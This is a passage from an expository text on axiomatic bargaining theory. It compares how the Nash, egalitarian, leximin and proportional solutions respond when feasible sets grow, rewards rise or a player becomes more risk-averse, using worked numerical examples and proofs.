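The improvement adds about εk′(u) to the slope, and the agreement moves until the slope is zero again. The original slope falls by 1/u² + (f′/f)² − f″/f per unit of u, which equals 2/u² − f″/f at the Nash point because f′/f = −1/u there. Player 1's payoff therefore rises by about εk′(u)/(2/u² − f″/f).

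Player 2's payoff changes for two reasons. The improvement itself adds a fraction εk, and the move towards player 1 removes a fraction equal to 1/u times the rise in player 1's payoff. Player 2 loses overall exactly when the second is larger, which gives the test

k′/k > 2/u − u·f″/f,

with everything evaluated at the original Nash point.

A sharply bending frontier has a very negative f″, which raises the threshold. The agreement then barely moves when player 2 loses less by conceding, so player 2 keeps most of the improvement. A corner is the extreme case, which is why a reward for X of up to 10 had no effect on the agreement at Z.

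Player 1 loses if k decreases with u. If k is constant, player 1's payoff does not change and player 2 keeps the whole improvement, as scale invariance requires. Both players gain only when k′/k is above zero and below the threshold.

The tariff talks give an example with a smooth frontier. In one version, Kıbrıs sets the Union's payoff at √(1 − t) and the candidate's at √t. The frontier is a quarter of a circle, and the Nash solution is t = 1/2, with a payoff of 0.707 for each side. With the Union as player 1, 2/u and −u·f″/f are both 2.83 at the Nash point, so the candidate loses from a small improvement if k′/k is above their sum, 5.66.

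Suppose joining brings the candidate a new benefit that raises its payoff by a fraction 0.1(1 − t)³, which is larger at lower tariffs. The increase is 1.25% at t = 0.5 and zero at t = 1. Since 1 − t = u², k(u) is u⁶ and k′/k is 6/u, which is 8.49 at t = 0.5, well above the threshold. The Nash tariff falls to 0.48, and the candidate's payoff falls from 0.707 to 0.703. Both ideal payoffs are still 1, so this is another violation of restricted monotonicity.

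If the benefit is instead a fraction 0.1(1 − t), it is worth 5% at a tariff of one half, and k′/k is only 2/u, or 2.83. The tariff falls slightly further than in the previous case, to 0.476, but the candidate's payoff rises to 0.726 because the benefit outweighs the larger concession.

### When nobody can lose

An improvement cannot make either player worse off under the Nash solution if the original feasible set is a triangle with corners at the disagreement point, player 1's best outcome and player 2's best outcome. This follows from a lower bound on what each player gets. Demuynck proves, as a step in Nash's theorem, that no feasible pair has a sum above 2 in units that put the Nash solution at (1, 1). Each player gets at least 0, so neither can get more than 2. In the original units, the Nash solution therefore gives each player at least half of the most that player could gain.

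This property is called midpoint domination, because each player gets at least the midpoint between their disagreement payoff and their ideal payoff. The rationale is that a good rule should do at least as well for both players as tossing a coin to decide who dictates the agreement. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, credits the axiom to Joel Sobel, who proved in 1981 that the Nash solution satisfies it. Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies both midpoint domination and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also satisfies midpoint domination.

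On a triangle, the coin toss is already efficient, so the Nash solution gives each player exactly half of its ideal gain. Adding agreements cannot lower either player's ideal payoff, and the Nash solution still gives each player at least half of its ideal gain, so neither player loses.

Without Z, the X, Y, Z example would start from a triangle. The Nash solution would initially be (10, 10), and raising player 2's reward for X to 14 would move it to (20, 14), so player 2 would gain 4. With Z, the agreement after the change is still (20, 14), but player 2 loses 1. Z matters only because it raises player 2's initial payoff from 10 to 15.

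The local test agrees with this result because the feasible set must remain convex after the improvement. A straight frontier has f″ = 0, so player 2 would lose if k′/k exceeded 2/u. Let h(u) = f(u)k(u), which is proportional to the extra payoff at each point. If the old frontier is straight from one axis to the other, h must be concave for the new frontier to be concave. Since h is also not negative at u = 0, its slope never exceeds h/u. At the Nash solution, this means that k′/k is at most 2/u, so the condition for a loss is never met. If the improvement were concentrated enough to break this limit, the players could use lotteries to fill in the dent in the frontier, which would spread the improvement out.

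In the X, Y, Z example, the corner at Z allows the improvement to be concentrated between Z and X. The extra payoff is zero from Y to Z and then rises steeply towards X. This function is not concave, but the old frontier bends sharply enough at Z to keep the new feasible set convex until x reaches 13⅓, when Z drops below the line from Y to X.

Midpoint domination protects player 2 from a loss on the tariff triangle but does not guarantee it a gain. The Nash solution there is (1, 0.5), with the Union as player 1 and the candidate as player 2. If the candidate's reward for a tariff of zero rises from 0 to 0.25, the frontier becomes the line from (0, 1) to (2, 0.25), and the Nash solution becomes (1.33, 0.5). If the reward rises to 0.5, the solution is (2, 0.5), so the Union's payoff has doubled and the candidate's has not changed. The candidate's payoff here is half the height at which the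 extended line meets the candidate's axis. The edge now pivots about (0, 1), which is on that axis, so the payoff stays at 0.5.

Kapeller and Steinerberger give an example in which one player gets only the guaranteed half of its possible gain. Player 1's payoff can be at most 1, player 2's can be at most 1 minus half of player 1's, and disagreement is worth 0.2 to player 1 and 0.1 to player 2. The Nash solution is (1, 0.5), which gives player 1 all of its possible gain of 0.8 and player 2 a gain of 0.4, half of its possible gain. Kapeller and Steinerberger remark that one could consider this unfair to player 2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (0.73, 0.63), which gives each player two thirds of its possible gain.

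The same lower bound limits how much player 2 can lose when its own rewards rise. Suppose every outcome is worth at least as much as disagreement to both players, and measure payoffs as gains over disagreement. Let the Nash solution be (n₁, n₂) before the rise and (m₁, m₂) after it. The players can still reach the old payoffs, so Demuynck's bound, applied to the new problem in the original units, gives n₁/m₁ + n₂/m₂ ≤ 2. Player 1's ideal payoff has not changed. Player 1 got at least half of it before the rise and gets at most all of it afterward, so n₁/m₁ ≥ 1/2. Therefore n₂/m₂ ≤ 3/2, which means player 2 keeps at least two thirds of its original gain, however much its rewards rise and whichever outcomes they rise for.

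One of the sets that Rachmilevitch considers has corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its Nash solution is (1, 1). If player 2's payoff at (2, 0) rises to 2/3, the Nash solution moves to (2, 2/3), so player 2 loses a third of its payoff and player 1 doubles its own. Player 2's payoff starts to fall as soon as its reward at (2, 0) rises above zero, because moving from (1, 1) towards (2, 0) already raised player 1's payoff by the same percentage as it lowered player 2's. In the X, Y, Z example, the largest loss is a fifth, from 15 to 12.

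### Weaker conditions that the Nash solution meets

The Nash solution fails all three standard monotonicity conditions but meets some weaker ones. One of these, twisting, comes from *Monotonicity and independence axioms* (1980). Suppose the feasible set changes but the agreement that the rule selected remains available. If every added option gives player 1 more than that agreement and every removed option gives player 1 less, twisting requires that player 1 not end up worse off. The same must hold for player 2.

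To see why the Nash solution meets this condition, suppose the new agreement gave player 1 less than the old one. Then the new agreement could not be one of the added options, so it must have been available before. The old agreement is still available, so both agreements were available both times. A rule that always selects the larger product cannot choose one the first time and the other the second time.

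In the X, Y, Z example with x = 12, all the new efficient agreements lie between Z and X and give player 1 more than 15 and player 2 less than 15. Twisting therefore requires that player 1's payoff not fall, and it rises to 20. Twisting does not limit player 2's loss, because it applies to the player whom the new options favour, regardless of whose reward went up. If player 2's reward for Y rises to 34 instead, all the new options give player 2 more than 15. Twisting then applies to player 2, whose payoff rises to 17, and permits player 1's loss.

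Another condition concerns bargaining over several issues, such as pay and pensions. In *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions*, Ponsati and Watson (1997) propose a weak requirement for such problems, called issue-by-issue monotonicity. They combine it with agenda independence, which requires a rule to give the same result whether the players negotiate all the issues together or settle them one after another, with no agreement taking effect until all are settled.

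Ponsati and Watson prove that the Nash solution is the only efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant solution that satisfies both issue-by-issue monotonicity and agenda independence. The Nash solution produces the loss in the X, Y, Z example, so issue-by-issue monotonicity must permit that loss. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also efficient, symmetric and scale invariant, so it must fail at least one of the two conditions. Ponsati and Watson see their theorem as a new way to understand independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is not one of their axioms.

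They also study two more procedures, and find that the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the players' payoffs, is the only efficient and symmetric rule that gives the same result under all four. Kıbrıs notes that the utilitarian rule also violates restricted monotonicity. In the X, Y, Z example it fails more abruptly than the Nash solution. The sum is 30 at Z and 20 + x at X, so the rule switches to X as soon as x passes 10, and player 2's payoff drops from 15 to just over 10.

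## Why the egalitarian solution never punishes an improvement

In the X, Y, Z example, player 2's payoff under the Nash solution falls from 15 to 14 when its reward for X rises from 0 to 14. Such losses cannot happen under the egalitarian solution. Suppose the feasible set grows from S to T while the disagreement point d stays the same. Let g be the largest equal gain that both players can have in S, so the egalitarian solution to S is (d₁ + g, d₂ + g). T contains S, so this point is also feasible in T. The largest equal gain in T is therefore at least g, and neither player gets less than before.

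This argument proves strong monotonicity for any number of players and for feasible sets of any shape. It requires the old equal-gain point to remain feasible, and free disposal guarantees this when a reward rises.

In the example, X is worth (20, x), Y is worth (0, 20) and Z is worth (15, 15). Z gives both players equal gains, so the egalitarian solution selects Z until some lottery gives both players more than 15. If player 1 gets 15 from a lottery between Y and X, player 2 gets 5 + 0.75x, which exceeds 15 when x exceeds 40/3, or about 13.3. Above that value, up to x = 20, the egalitarian solution is the lottery between Y and X that gives each player 400/(40 − x).

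| Player 2's reward for X | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (15, 15) | (15, 15) |
| 12 | (20, 12) | (15, 15) |
| 14 | (20, 14) | (15.4, 15.4) |
| 16 | (20, 16) | (16.7, 16.7) |
| 20 | (20, 20) | (20, 20) |
| 25 | (20, 25) | (20, 20) |

Between x = 10 and x = 20, player 2 gets more under the egalitarian solution than under the Nash solution, and player 1 gets less. At x = 12, player 1 gets 5 less and player 2 gets 3 more. At x = 25, player 2 could get 5 more without reducing player 1's reward, but the egalitarian solution leaves those 5 units unused.

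The guarantee doesn't depend on lotteries. Without them, both players get 15 from Z until x passes 15. They then choose X, and player 1 throws away 20 − x so that each gets x. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, allows non-convex feasible sets because players may have no way to randomise or may consider an issue too important to gamble on.

### Kalai's theorem

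Other rules are strongly monotone too. A rule that always selects the disagreement point never makes anyone worse off when the feasible set grows, but it is useless. Kalai showed that a few mild extra conditions leave only the egalitarian solution. In the two-player version that Kıbrıs proves, it is the only rule that meets these four conditions:

- *Weak Pareto optimality*: the players never end up at a point where both could gain.
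- *Symmetry*, as in Nash's theorem.
- *Translation invariance*: shifting all of a player's payoffs by a constant changes nobody's gain.
- *Strong monotonicity*.

The axioms for the egalitarian solution replace Nash's scale invariance with translation invariance and his independence of irrelevant alternatives with strong monotonicity, and they require a weaker form of efficiency. Rachmilevitch later pointed out that Kalai imposes translation invariance only implicitly, because his model always sets the disagreement point at zero.

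To prove the theorem, let F be any rule that meets the four conditions. Translation invariance lets us shift payoffs so that disagreement is at (0, 0). Let (g, g) be the egalitarian solution to a problem with feasible set S. By free disposal, S contains the square of all pairs in which each player gets between 0 and g. The square is symmetric, so F must select (g, g) there by symmetry and weak Pareto optimality. Since S contains the square, F gives each player at least g in S by strong monotonicity. If (g, g) is on the Pareto frontier of S, neither player can get more without the other getting less than g, so F selects (g, g).

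If (g, g) is only on the weak Pareto frontier, one player could get more than g while the other still gets g, so the proof needs another step. Take the rectangle of all non-negative pairs up to (1, 0.5), where g is 0.5, and suppose F selected (0.8, 0.5). Now add an agreement worth (0.6, 0.6). In the larger set, (0.6, 0.6) is the egalitarian solution and is on the Pareto frontier, so F must select it. Enlarging the set would then lower player 1's payoff from 0.8 to 0.6, which contradicts strong monotonicity. The same argument rules out any payoff above 0.5 for player 1, because the added agreement can be as close to (0.5, 0.5) as we like. Vartiainen leaves out this step, so his shorter proof covers only problems in which (g, g) is on the Pareto frontier.

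### What the Nash solution lacks

The egalitarian solution can also be derived without assuming monotonicity, and this derivation isolates where it differs from the Nash solution. Xu and Yoshihara (2004), in *A New Insight into Three Bargaining Solutions in Convex Problems*, use a condition called expansion independence, which requires the players to keep the old agreement if the feasible set grows and that agreement is still on the Pareto frontier. Their rationale is that any move away from an efficient agreement hurts somebody.

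Xu and Yoshihara prove that the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and expansion independence. The Nash solution satisfies the first three. It fails expansion independence in the X, Y, Z example when x is between 10 and 13.3, because it moves towards X even though Z is still on the Pareto frontier.

We can use the Nash solution's choice of (20, 12) at x = 12 to see why the four conditions exclude unequal gains:

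1. If the players could reach only the pairs up to (20, 12), independence of irrelevant alternatives would keep the choice at (20, 12).
2. Now add the mirror image of this rectangle, with corner (12, 20), and all the lotteries between the two rectangles. The point (20, 12) is still on the Pareto frontier, so expansion independence keeps the choice there.
3. The enlarged set is symmetric, so symmetry and weak Pareto optimality require (16, 16), which is a contradiction.

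Xu and Yoshihara note that strong monotonicity and weak Pareto optimality together imply both independence conditions, but the converse is false. Their theorem therefore derives the egalitarian solution from weaker assumptions than Kalai's. Someone who rejects strong monotonicity but accepts their four conditions must still accept the egalitarian solution.

### Unequal weights

Without symmetry, the rules that satisfy strong monotonicity and the other axioms are the proportional solutions, which can favour one player. Each has two positive weights, p₁ and p₂, and selects the highest feasible point at which the players' gains are in the ratio p₁ to p₂. The egalitarian solution is the case with equal weights.

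With weights 2 and 1, the solution to the X, Y, Z example is (17.1, 8.6) when x is 0 and (20, 10) when x is 14. Player 2 gets much less than under equal weights, but the improvement still raises player 2's payoff. Using these weights is equivalent to halving the numbers that represent player 1's gains and then applying the egalitarian solution, so choosing weights amounts to choosing units.

To get this family, we replace symmetry with two conditions that Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, lists among those behind Kalai's result. Homogeneity requires that multiplying both players' payoffs by the same constant multiplies the solution by that constant. Strong individual rationality requires that both players gain something. The proof then has three steps:

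1. Put disagreement at (0, 0) and apply the rule to the triangle of non-negative pairs with a sum of at most 1. Call the result p. Weak Pareto optimality puts p on the slanted side, and both of its entries are positive. These entries are the weights.
2. Take any feasible set T whose frontier has no horizontal or vertical stretch. By homogeneity, we can rescale T so that p lies on its frontier. The triangle contains the overlap of T and the triangle, so by strong monotonicity neither player gets more in the overlap than p gives them. But p is itself in the overlap, so if either player got less, both could gain. The rule therefore selects p in the overlap.
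3. T also contains the overlap, so each player gets at least as much in T as p gives them. Since p is on the Pareto frontier of T, the rule selects p there too.

The result extends to feasible sets with flat stretches because the solution is continuous, meaning that a small change in the feasible set changes the solution only slightly. Continuity follows from homogeneity and strong monotonicity. A set that differs only slightly from S lies between a slightly shrunk copy of S and a slightly enlarged one, so its solution lies between two nearly equal multiples of the solution to S.

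Carvalho restates the theorems of Kalai and Roth, replacing strong monotonicity with the weaker conditions of independence of irrelevant alternatives and a form of individual monotonicity. Continuity then has to be a separate axiom. He proves that it is needed only because of feasible sets with flat stretches, and he constructs a discontinuous rule that meets all the other axioms.

In one version of Carvalho's rule, player 1 gets its maximum and player 2 gets 0.8 times as much, if that is feasible. Otherwise, the players choose the highest feasible point at which player 2 gets 0.4 times as much as player 1. On the rectangle up to (1, 0.8), the rule selects (1, 0.8). Adding an agreement worth (1.1, 0) raises player 1's maximum, and the rule then selects about (1.05, 0.42), so player 2 loses almost half its payoff. Individual monotonicity permits this loss because player 1's maximum rose, but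 strong monotonicity forbids it.

*On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* notes that Kalai restricted the family to positive weights. If player 2's weight were zero, player 1 would take everything it could while player 2 stayed at its disagreement payoff. This dictatorial rule is also strongly monotone, so strong monotonicity alone doesn't guarantee a fair division.

In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) extend the family to games in which smaller groups of players can also cooperate. Given some weak axioms, their egalitarian solutions are the only monotone ones. They also show that monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for full cooperation when all players maximise their own payoffs and can control how far they cooperate.

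### Agreeing in stages

Negotiators often settle an easy part of a problem first and bargain over the rest from there. Kalai's condition of step-by-step negotiation requires that this not change the final agreement. Suppose T contains S and both problems have disagreement point d. The players first agree on F(S, d), then bargain over T with that agreement as their fallback. The condition requires that F(T, F(S, d)) = F(T, d), provided that T contains an agreement that both players prefer to F(S, d).

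The egalitarian solution meets this condition because both stages move the payoffs along the same line. The first stage gives each player a gain of g, and the second raises both payoffs equally until they reach the edge of T. Going there directly would have led to the same point. The other proportional solutions work the same way, with gains in the ratio of the weights.

Step-by-step negotiation also explains why these solutions are strongly monotone. No player accepts less than its fallback, so F(T, F(S, d)) gives each player at least what F(S, d) does. If F(T, F(S, d)) equals F(T, d), the result of bargaining over T directly, then no player loses when S grows to T.

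The Nash solution lacks this property. Suppose the players in the X, Y, Z example sign an agreement on Z, and player 2's reward for X then rises from 0 to 14. The fallback is now (15, 15), so the Nash solution maximises (u₁ − 15)(u₂ − 15) on the line u₂ = 20 − 0.3u₁. The maximum is at about (15.83, 15.25), so both players gain from the improvement. If the improvement comes before they sign, the result is (20, 14), and player 2 gets less than the 15 from Z.

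Signing early thus protects player 2, and any rule that gives each player at least its fallback payoff would do the same. But player 1 gets about 4.2 more by waiting, so it has a reason to delay if it expects the improvement. Under the egalitarian solution, each player gets about 15.4 whether they sign before or after the improvement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also depends on the order, giving (15.4, 15.4) if the players bargain once, after the improvement, and (15.83, 15.25) if they have already signed an agreement on Z.

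Rachmilevitch's paper on gradual negotiations turns this into a condition about uncertainty, called interim improvement. Suppose the players know the disagreement point but do not yet know whether the feasible set will be S or the larger set T. If talks might break down while they wait, they would like to sign a temporary contract that makes both better off than disagreement. The condition requires that at least one such contract leave the final agreement unchanged under both S and T.

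In the tariff talks, the Union's payoff is 2(1 − t), and the candidate's may turn out to be either t or 2t. The egalitarian solution is (2/3, 2/3) in the first case and (1, 1) in the second, and a temporary contract worth (0.5, 0.5) changes neither. The Nash solution, with the Union's payoff listed first, is (1, 0.5) in the first case and (1, 1) in the second. A contract leaves the first result unchanged only if it gives the Union exactly twice as much as the candidate, and the second only if it gives them the same amount. Only (0, 0) does both, so under the Nash solution every contract that improves on disagreement shifts at least one of the final agreements, and one side has a reason to object.

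Rachmilevitch proves that the proportional solutions are the only ones that satisfy interim improvement, individual rationality (no player gets less than its disagreement payoff), translation invariance and continuity in the feasible set. This supports the egalitarian solution for parties who expect their options to change during the talks. He acknowledges a weakness in the condition, which is that it applies to any two nested sets of payoffs, including ones from unrelated negotiations.

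### Unused gains

On the rectangle of non-negative pairs up to (1, 0.5), the egalitarian solution is (0.5, 0.5). Player 1 could have 1 without player 2 getting less, so the solution is only weakly Pareto optimal. The waste can be arbitrarily large, since the solution would still be (0.5, 0.5) if the corner were at (1000, 0.5).

Kıbrıs notes that the egalitarian solution is fully Pareto optimal if the frontier has no horizontal or vertical stretch. The solution wastes reward when one player reaches the most it can get while the other's gain is still larger. For example, suppose that in the B-or-S game, matching on B pays (4, 1) and matching on S pays (3, 1.5). Player 2 can never get more than 1.5, so the egalitarian solution is (1.5, 1.5), and player 1 has to throw away half of its reward for S.

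The usual fix is leximin, which maximises the worst-off player's gain, then the next worst-off player's, and so on. With two players, it starts from the egalitarian solution and then raises either player's gain as far as possible without lowering the other's. On the rectangle it selects (1, 0.5), and in the X, Y, Z example with x = 25 it selects (20, 25).

Leximin is Pareto optimal but not strongly monotone. If an agreement worth (0, 1) is added to the rectangle, the frontier becomes the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5), and leximin selects (2/3, 2/3). Player 1's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3, although every earlier agreement is still available.

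A much smaller improvement can cause an even larger loss. If the added agreement is worth (0, 0.51) instead, leximin selects about (0.505, 0.505), so player 1 loses almost half its payoff and player 2 gains 0.005. The egalitarian solution moves only from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.505, 0.505). Rachmilevitch uses leximin as his example of a rule that meets all of his conditions except continuity.

This jump also shows that leximin prevents waste only when the frontier is exactly flat. If the frontier slopes even slightly, leximin and the egalitarian solution agree, and player 1 may give up a large gain so that player 2 can have a tiny one. This outcome is Pareto optimal, but it loses almost as much total reward as the egalitarian solution does on a flat frontier.

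Leximin also fails step-by-step negotiation. Suppose the rectangle grows into the triangle of non-negative pairs with a sum of at most 3. If the players bargain over the triangle directly, leximin selects (1.5, 1.5). If they first agree on (1, 0.5) and use it as their fallback, it selects (1.75, 1.25), so player 1 keeps the advantage from the first stage.

With two players, leximin still satisfies individual monotonicity. Player 1 gets more than the equal gain only if player 2 already gets its ideal payoff. If the feasible set grows and player 2's ideal payoff stays the same, player 2 still gets that payoff, and the most player 1 can get at the same time cannot fall. In the example above, player 1 loses because the new agreement doubles player 2's ideal payoff.

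With more players, the result depends on how we state the monotonicity condition. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, characterises a scale-invariant version of leximin and applies individual monotonicity only on comparable domains. Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, finds that individual monotonicity is much stronger when it also covers agreements that leave someone below the disagreement point, and uses this stronger version to characterise leximin. Driesen (2016) examines a characterisation that combines Pareto optimality, individual monotonicity, a consistency condition and anonymity, which requires that the players' names not matter. *The lexicographic egalitarian solution* (1988) instead uses a form of monotonicity that covers only additional resources. All four give some protection against losses, but less than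 the egalitarian solution does.

### Higher rewards without free disposal

Kıbrıs notes that without free disposal, the egalitarian solution may not be even weakly Pareto optimal. The gains it gives the players can also fall when a reward rises, as in the joint job when player 1's reward goes from 2 to 6. The natural replacement is to maximise the smaller gain without requiring the gains to be equal. This rule still selects the job after the increase.

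Suppose any reward rises and the disagreement point stays the same. Under every joint policy and every lottery, each player gains at least as much as before, so the smaller of the two gains is at least as large as before. The egalitarian solution maximizes this smaller gain, so the maximum cannot fall. This argument compares each agreement's payoffs before and after the change, so the old payoffs don't need to remain feasible.

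The guarantee applies to the smaller gain, not to a particular player's gain. Suppose the players can choose agreement A, worth (1, 0.5), or agreement B, worth (0, 0.4), and cannot throw payoff away. The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller gain, so it selects A. If player 2's reward for B rises to 1, the solution selects a lottery with probability 2/3 on A, worth (2/3, 2/3). The smaller gain rises from 0.5 to 2/3, but player 1's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

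In a two-player problem where leximin breaks ties, raising player 2's reward cannot make player 2 worse off. If player 2 had the smaller gain before the change, it still gets at least that much, because the smaller gain cannot fall. If player 2 had the larger gain, player 1 must already have been at its maximum, since otherwise a lottery could have raised the smaller gain. Raising player 2's reward doesn't change player 1's maximum, so player 1 stays there, and leximin gives player 2 the most it can get alongside that. Without the tie-break, player 2 could lose, because several agreements can have the same smaller gain and a rule based only on that gain could switch to one that is worse for player 2.

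## Rescaled rewards and risk aversion

The egalitarian solution protects each player's payoff, but the scale used to measure payoffs is a choice. In the tariff talks, the Union wants a low tariff and the candidate country wants a high one. We can rescale either side's payoffs or change their curvature without changing how that side ranks the possible tariffs. These changes therefore show how much the protection helps a player that cares about the tariff itself.

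### Doubling the Union's payoffs

At tariff t, the Union's payoff is k(1 − t) and the candidate's is t, with disagreement worth 0 to both. The Union's share is 1 − t. The Nash solution maximises kt(1 − t), and the constant k does not change where the maximum lies, so the tariff is always 1/2. The egalitarian solution sets k(1 − t) equal to t, which gives t = k/(1 + k).

| k | Nash tariff | Egalitarian tariff | Union's share, egalitarian | Each side's payoff, egalitarian |
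|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

When k rises from 1 to 2, the Union's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and its payoff goes from 1/2 on the old scale to 2/3 on the new one. Under strong monotonicity, this change in payoff counts as a gain. But the old tariff would be worth 1 on the new scale, so the Union has lost a third of its payoff, measured on that scale.

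Whether the Union has a complaint depends on what the doubling represents. If it only expresses the same preferences in a smaller unit, the Union now faces a higher tariff for no reason. But if trade between the two sides has doubled, so that every tariff brings the Union twice as much money, the Union has more than before and the candidate shares in the growth.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, give an example in which one player's actual rewards change. Two people divide 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to either of them. Then the chips become worth two cents each to player 2. The Nash solution is scale invariant, so it gives each player 25 chips in both cases, and player 2's money goes from 25 cents to 50. The egalitarian solution moves about 8 chips to player 1, and each player gets about 33 cents. Although the scale invariance axiom applies to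 this case, Volij and Winter point out that the usual argument for it, that a solution should depend on preferences and not on how we write them down, does not cover the case.

A different argument for scale invariance does cover real changes. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reads it as the principle of justice that your share of a pie should not depend on how intensely the other player wants it. He also applies it to risks from outside the negotiation. Suppose that, whatever the tariff, the Union has an even chance of losing everything it gained from the deal, while the candidate keeps its gains. This halves the Union's payoffs, and the egalitarian tariff drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so the candidate bears part of a risk unrelated to the candidate. The Nash tariff stays at 1/2.

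### A more risk-averse candidate

Now let the Union's payoff be 1 − t again and change the candidate's from t to √t, which makes the candidate more averse to risk. It now values a coin toss between tariffs of 0 and 1 only as much as a certain tariff of 1/4, rather than 1/2 as before.

The Nash solution maximises (1 − t)√t, so the tariff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The egalitarian solution sets 1 − t equal to √t, so the tariff falls to about 0.38. The candidate's payoff rises to 0.58 and 0.62 respectively, because √t is larger than t, but the old and new payoffs are again measured on different scales. On the new scale the old tariff is worth 0.71 to the candidate, which would have preferred it.

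Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this effect is general for both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. De Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983) state the property exactly in *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions*. In any two-player problem, replacing one player's payoff s with k(s), where k is increasing and concave, makes that player at least as risk-averse as before and does not lower the other player's payoff.

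The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two payoffs, so the tariff falls as long as a cut raises the Union's payoff by a larger percentage than it lowers the other side's. At a tariff of 1/2, a cut of 0.01 raises the Union's payoff by 2%. It lowers t by 2% too, but √t by only about 1%, so the tariff keeps falling. At 1/3, the same cut raises the Union's payoff by about 1.5% and lowers √t by about 1.5%, so the tariff falls no further.

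These percentages are also the risks of breakdown that each side would accept. At a tariff of 1/2, the Union would accept a risk of just under 2% that the talks collapse in order to lower the tariff by 0.01. A candidate with payoff t would accept the same risk to raise it by 0.01. A candidate with payoff √t would accept only about 1% and, being more afraid of losing the deal, would concede.

de Koster and colleagues have a short proof that doesn't mention the product at all. It uses Pareto optimality, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the condition that nobody gets less than the disagreement payoff. Here it is for the tariff talks.

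1. Suppose the candidate became more risk-averse and the tariff rose from t₀ to t₁, which would hurt the Union. By scale invariance, we can choose the unit of the candidate's new payoffs so that t₁ is worth the same to it as before.
2. The new payoff function is a concave transformation of the old one, and the two agree at disagreement and at t₁. At every tariff between t₀ and t₁, the new payoff is therefore at least as high as the old.
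3. With free disposal, the old payoff pairs for these tariffs are still feasible. Shrink both problems to just those pairs and their lotteries with disagreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps the choice at t₀ in the old problem and at t₁ in the new one. But the two shrunken problems are identical, so the rule would have to choose two different points from one set.

### How the egalitarian response depends on the unit

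The egalitarian tariff is 0.38 only for one choice of payoff unit, although it looks like a milder version of the same effect. Candidates with payoffs √t and 0.5√t have the same preferences over tariffs and gambles.

| Candidate's payoff | Nash tariff | Egalitarian tariff |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| √t | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.71√t | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.5√t | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The last three rows describe the same candidate on three different scales. The candidate's risk aversion helps the Union on the first scale, makes no difference on the second, and hurts the Union on the third. Under the egalitarian solution, the effect of risk aversion is therefore undetermined until the scale is fixed.

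Another theorem from the 1981 paper shows that any Pareto-optimal rule under which a player never loses when its opponent becomes more risk-averse must be scale invariant. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant counts as a concave transformation, and so does reversing the change. The other player cannot lose in either direction, so its payoff must stay the same, and Pareto optimality then fixes the first player's outcome too.

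### Where the risk-aversion result fails

The theorem assumes that agreements carry no risk. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, study agreements that may leave a player worse off than disagreement. A more risk-averse player then needs better terms to agree, and the Nash solution can give it more.

Suppose a joint project succeeds with probability 3/4 and pays 10 for the two players to divide. If it fails, player 1 gets nothing and player 2 loses 2. When both players value money linearly, the Nash solution gives player 2 about 5.33 of the 10 if the project succeeds. If player 2 instead counts each unit of loss as two, which makes it more risk-averse, its share rises to about 5.67.

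The result also depends on which gambles the player dislikes. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that a player can be more averse than another to almost every gamble and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. For example, a desperate candidate's payoff might rise from 0 to 0.9 as the tariff goes from 0 to 0.1, then linearly to 1 at a tariff of 1. For gambles among tariffs above 0.1, this candidate is risk-neutral and the one with payoff √t is risk-averse. Yet under the Nash solution, the desperate candidate gets a tariff of only 0.1 against the Union, while the other gets 1/3. This is because the desperate candidate cares much more about getting a deal than about which deal it gets. Rausser and Simon find that only aversion to gambles over poor outcomes matters for the Nash solution, and breakdown is the poorest outcome.

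Interpretation is also a puzzle, since nothing in the tariff agreement is random. Volij and Winter cite Roth's suggestion that the risk is strategic, in that neither player knows what the other will do, so each fears a breakdown. They object that this risk is outside the model, and replace expected utility with Menahem Yaari's dual theory, in which people value money linearly and show their attitude to risk by distorting probabilities. When two risk-averse players divide a sum of money, a change in either one's risk aversion no longer affects the Nash division. When both love risk, the one who becomes more risk-loving gets less, the opposite of the usual result.

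Osborne also gets a different result from a bargaining model in which each player waits for the other to give in without knowing the other's type. In that model, a player can end up worse off when its opponent's risk aversion changes, and may even want to appear more risk-averse than it is. I think the theorem is solid as a property of the Nash formula but much weaker as a prediction of what risk-averse negotiators will get.

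### Comparing one player's gains with another's

Equalising gains makes sense only if a unit of player 1's payoff is in some respect worth the same as a unit of player 2's. Kıbrıs observes that the egalitarian rule therefore treats payoff functions as more than representations of preferences. Conditions that do not state this assumption can also imply it. Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, proved that any solution satisfying four conditions, one of them about bargaining over a sequence of problems, must equalise the players' gains on some pair of scales.

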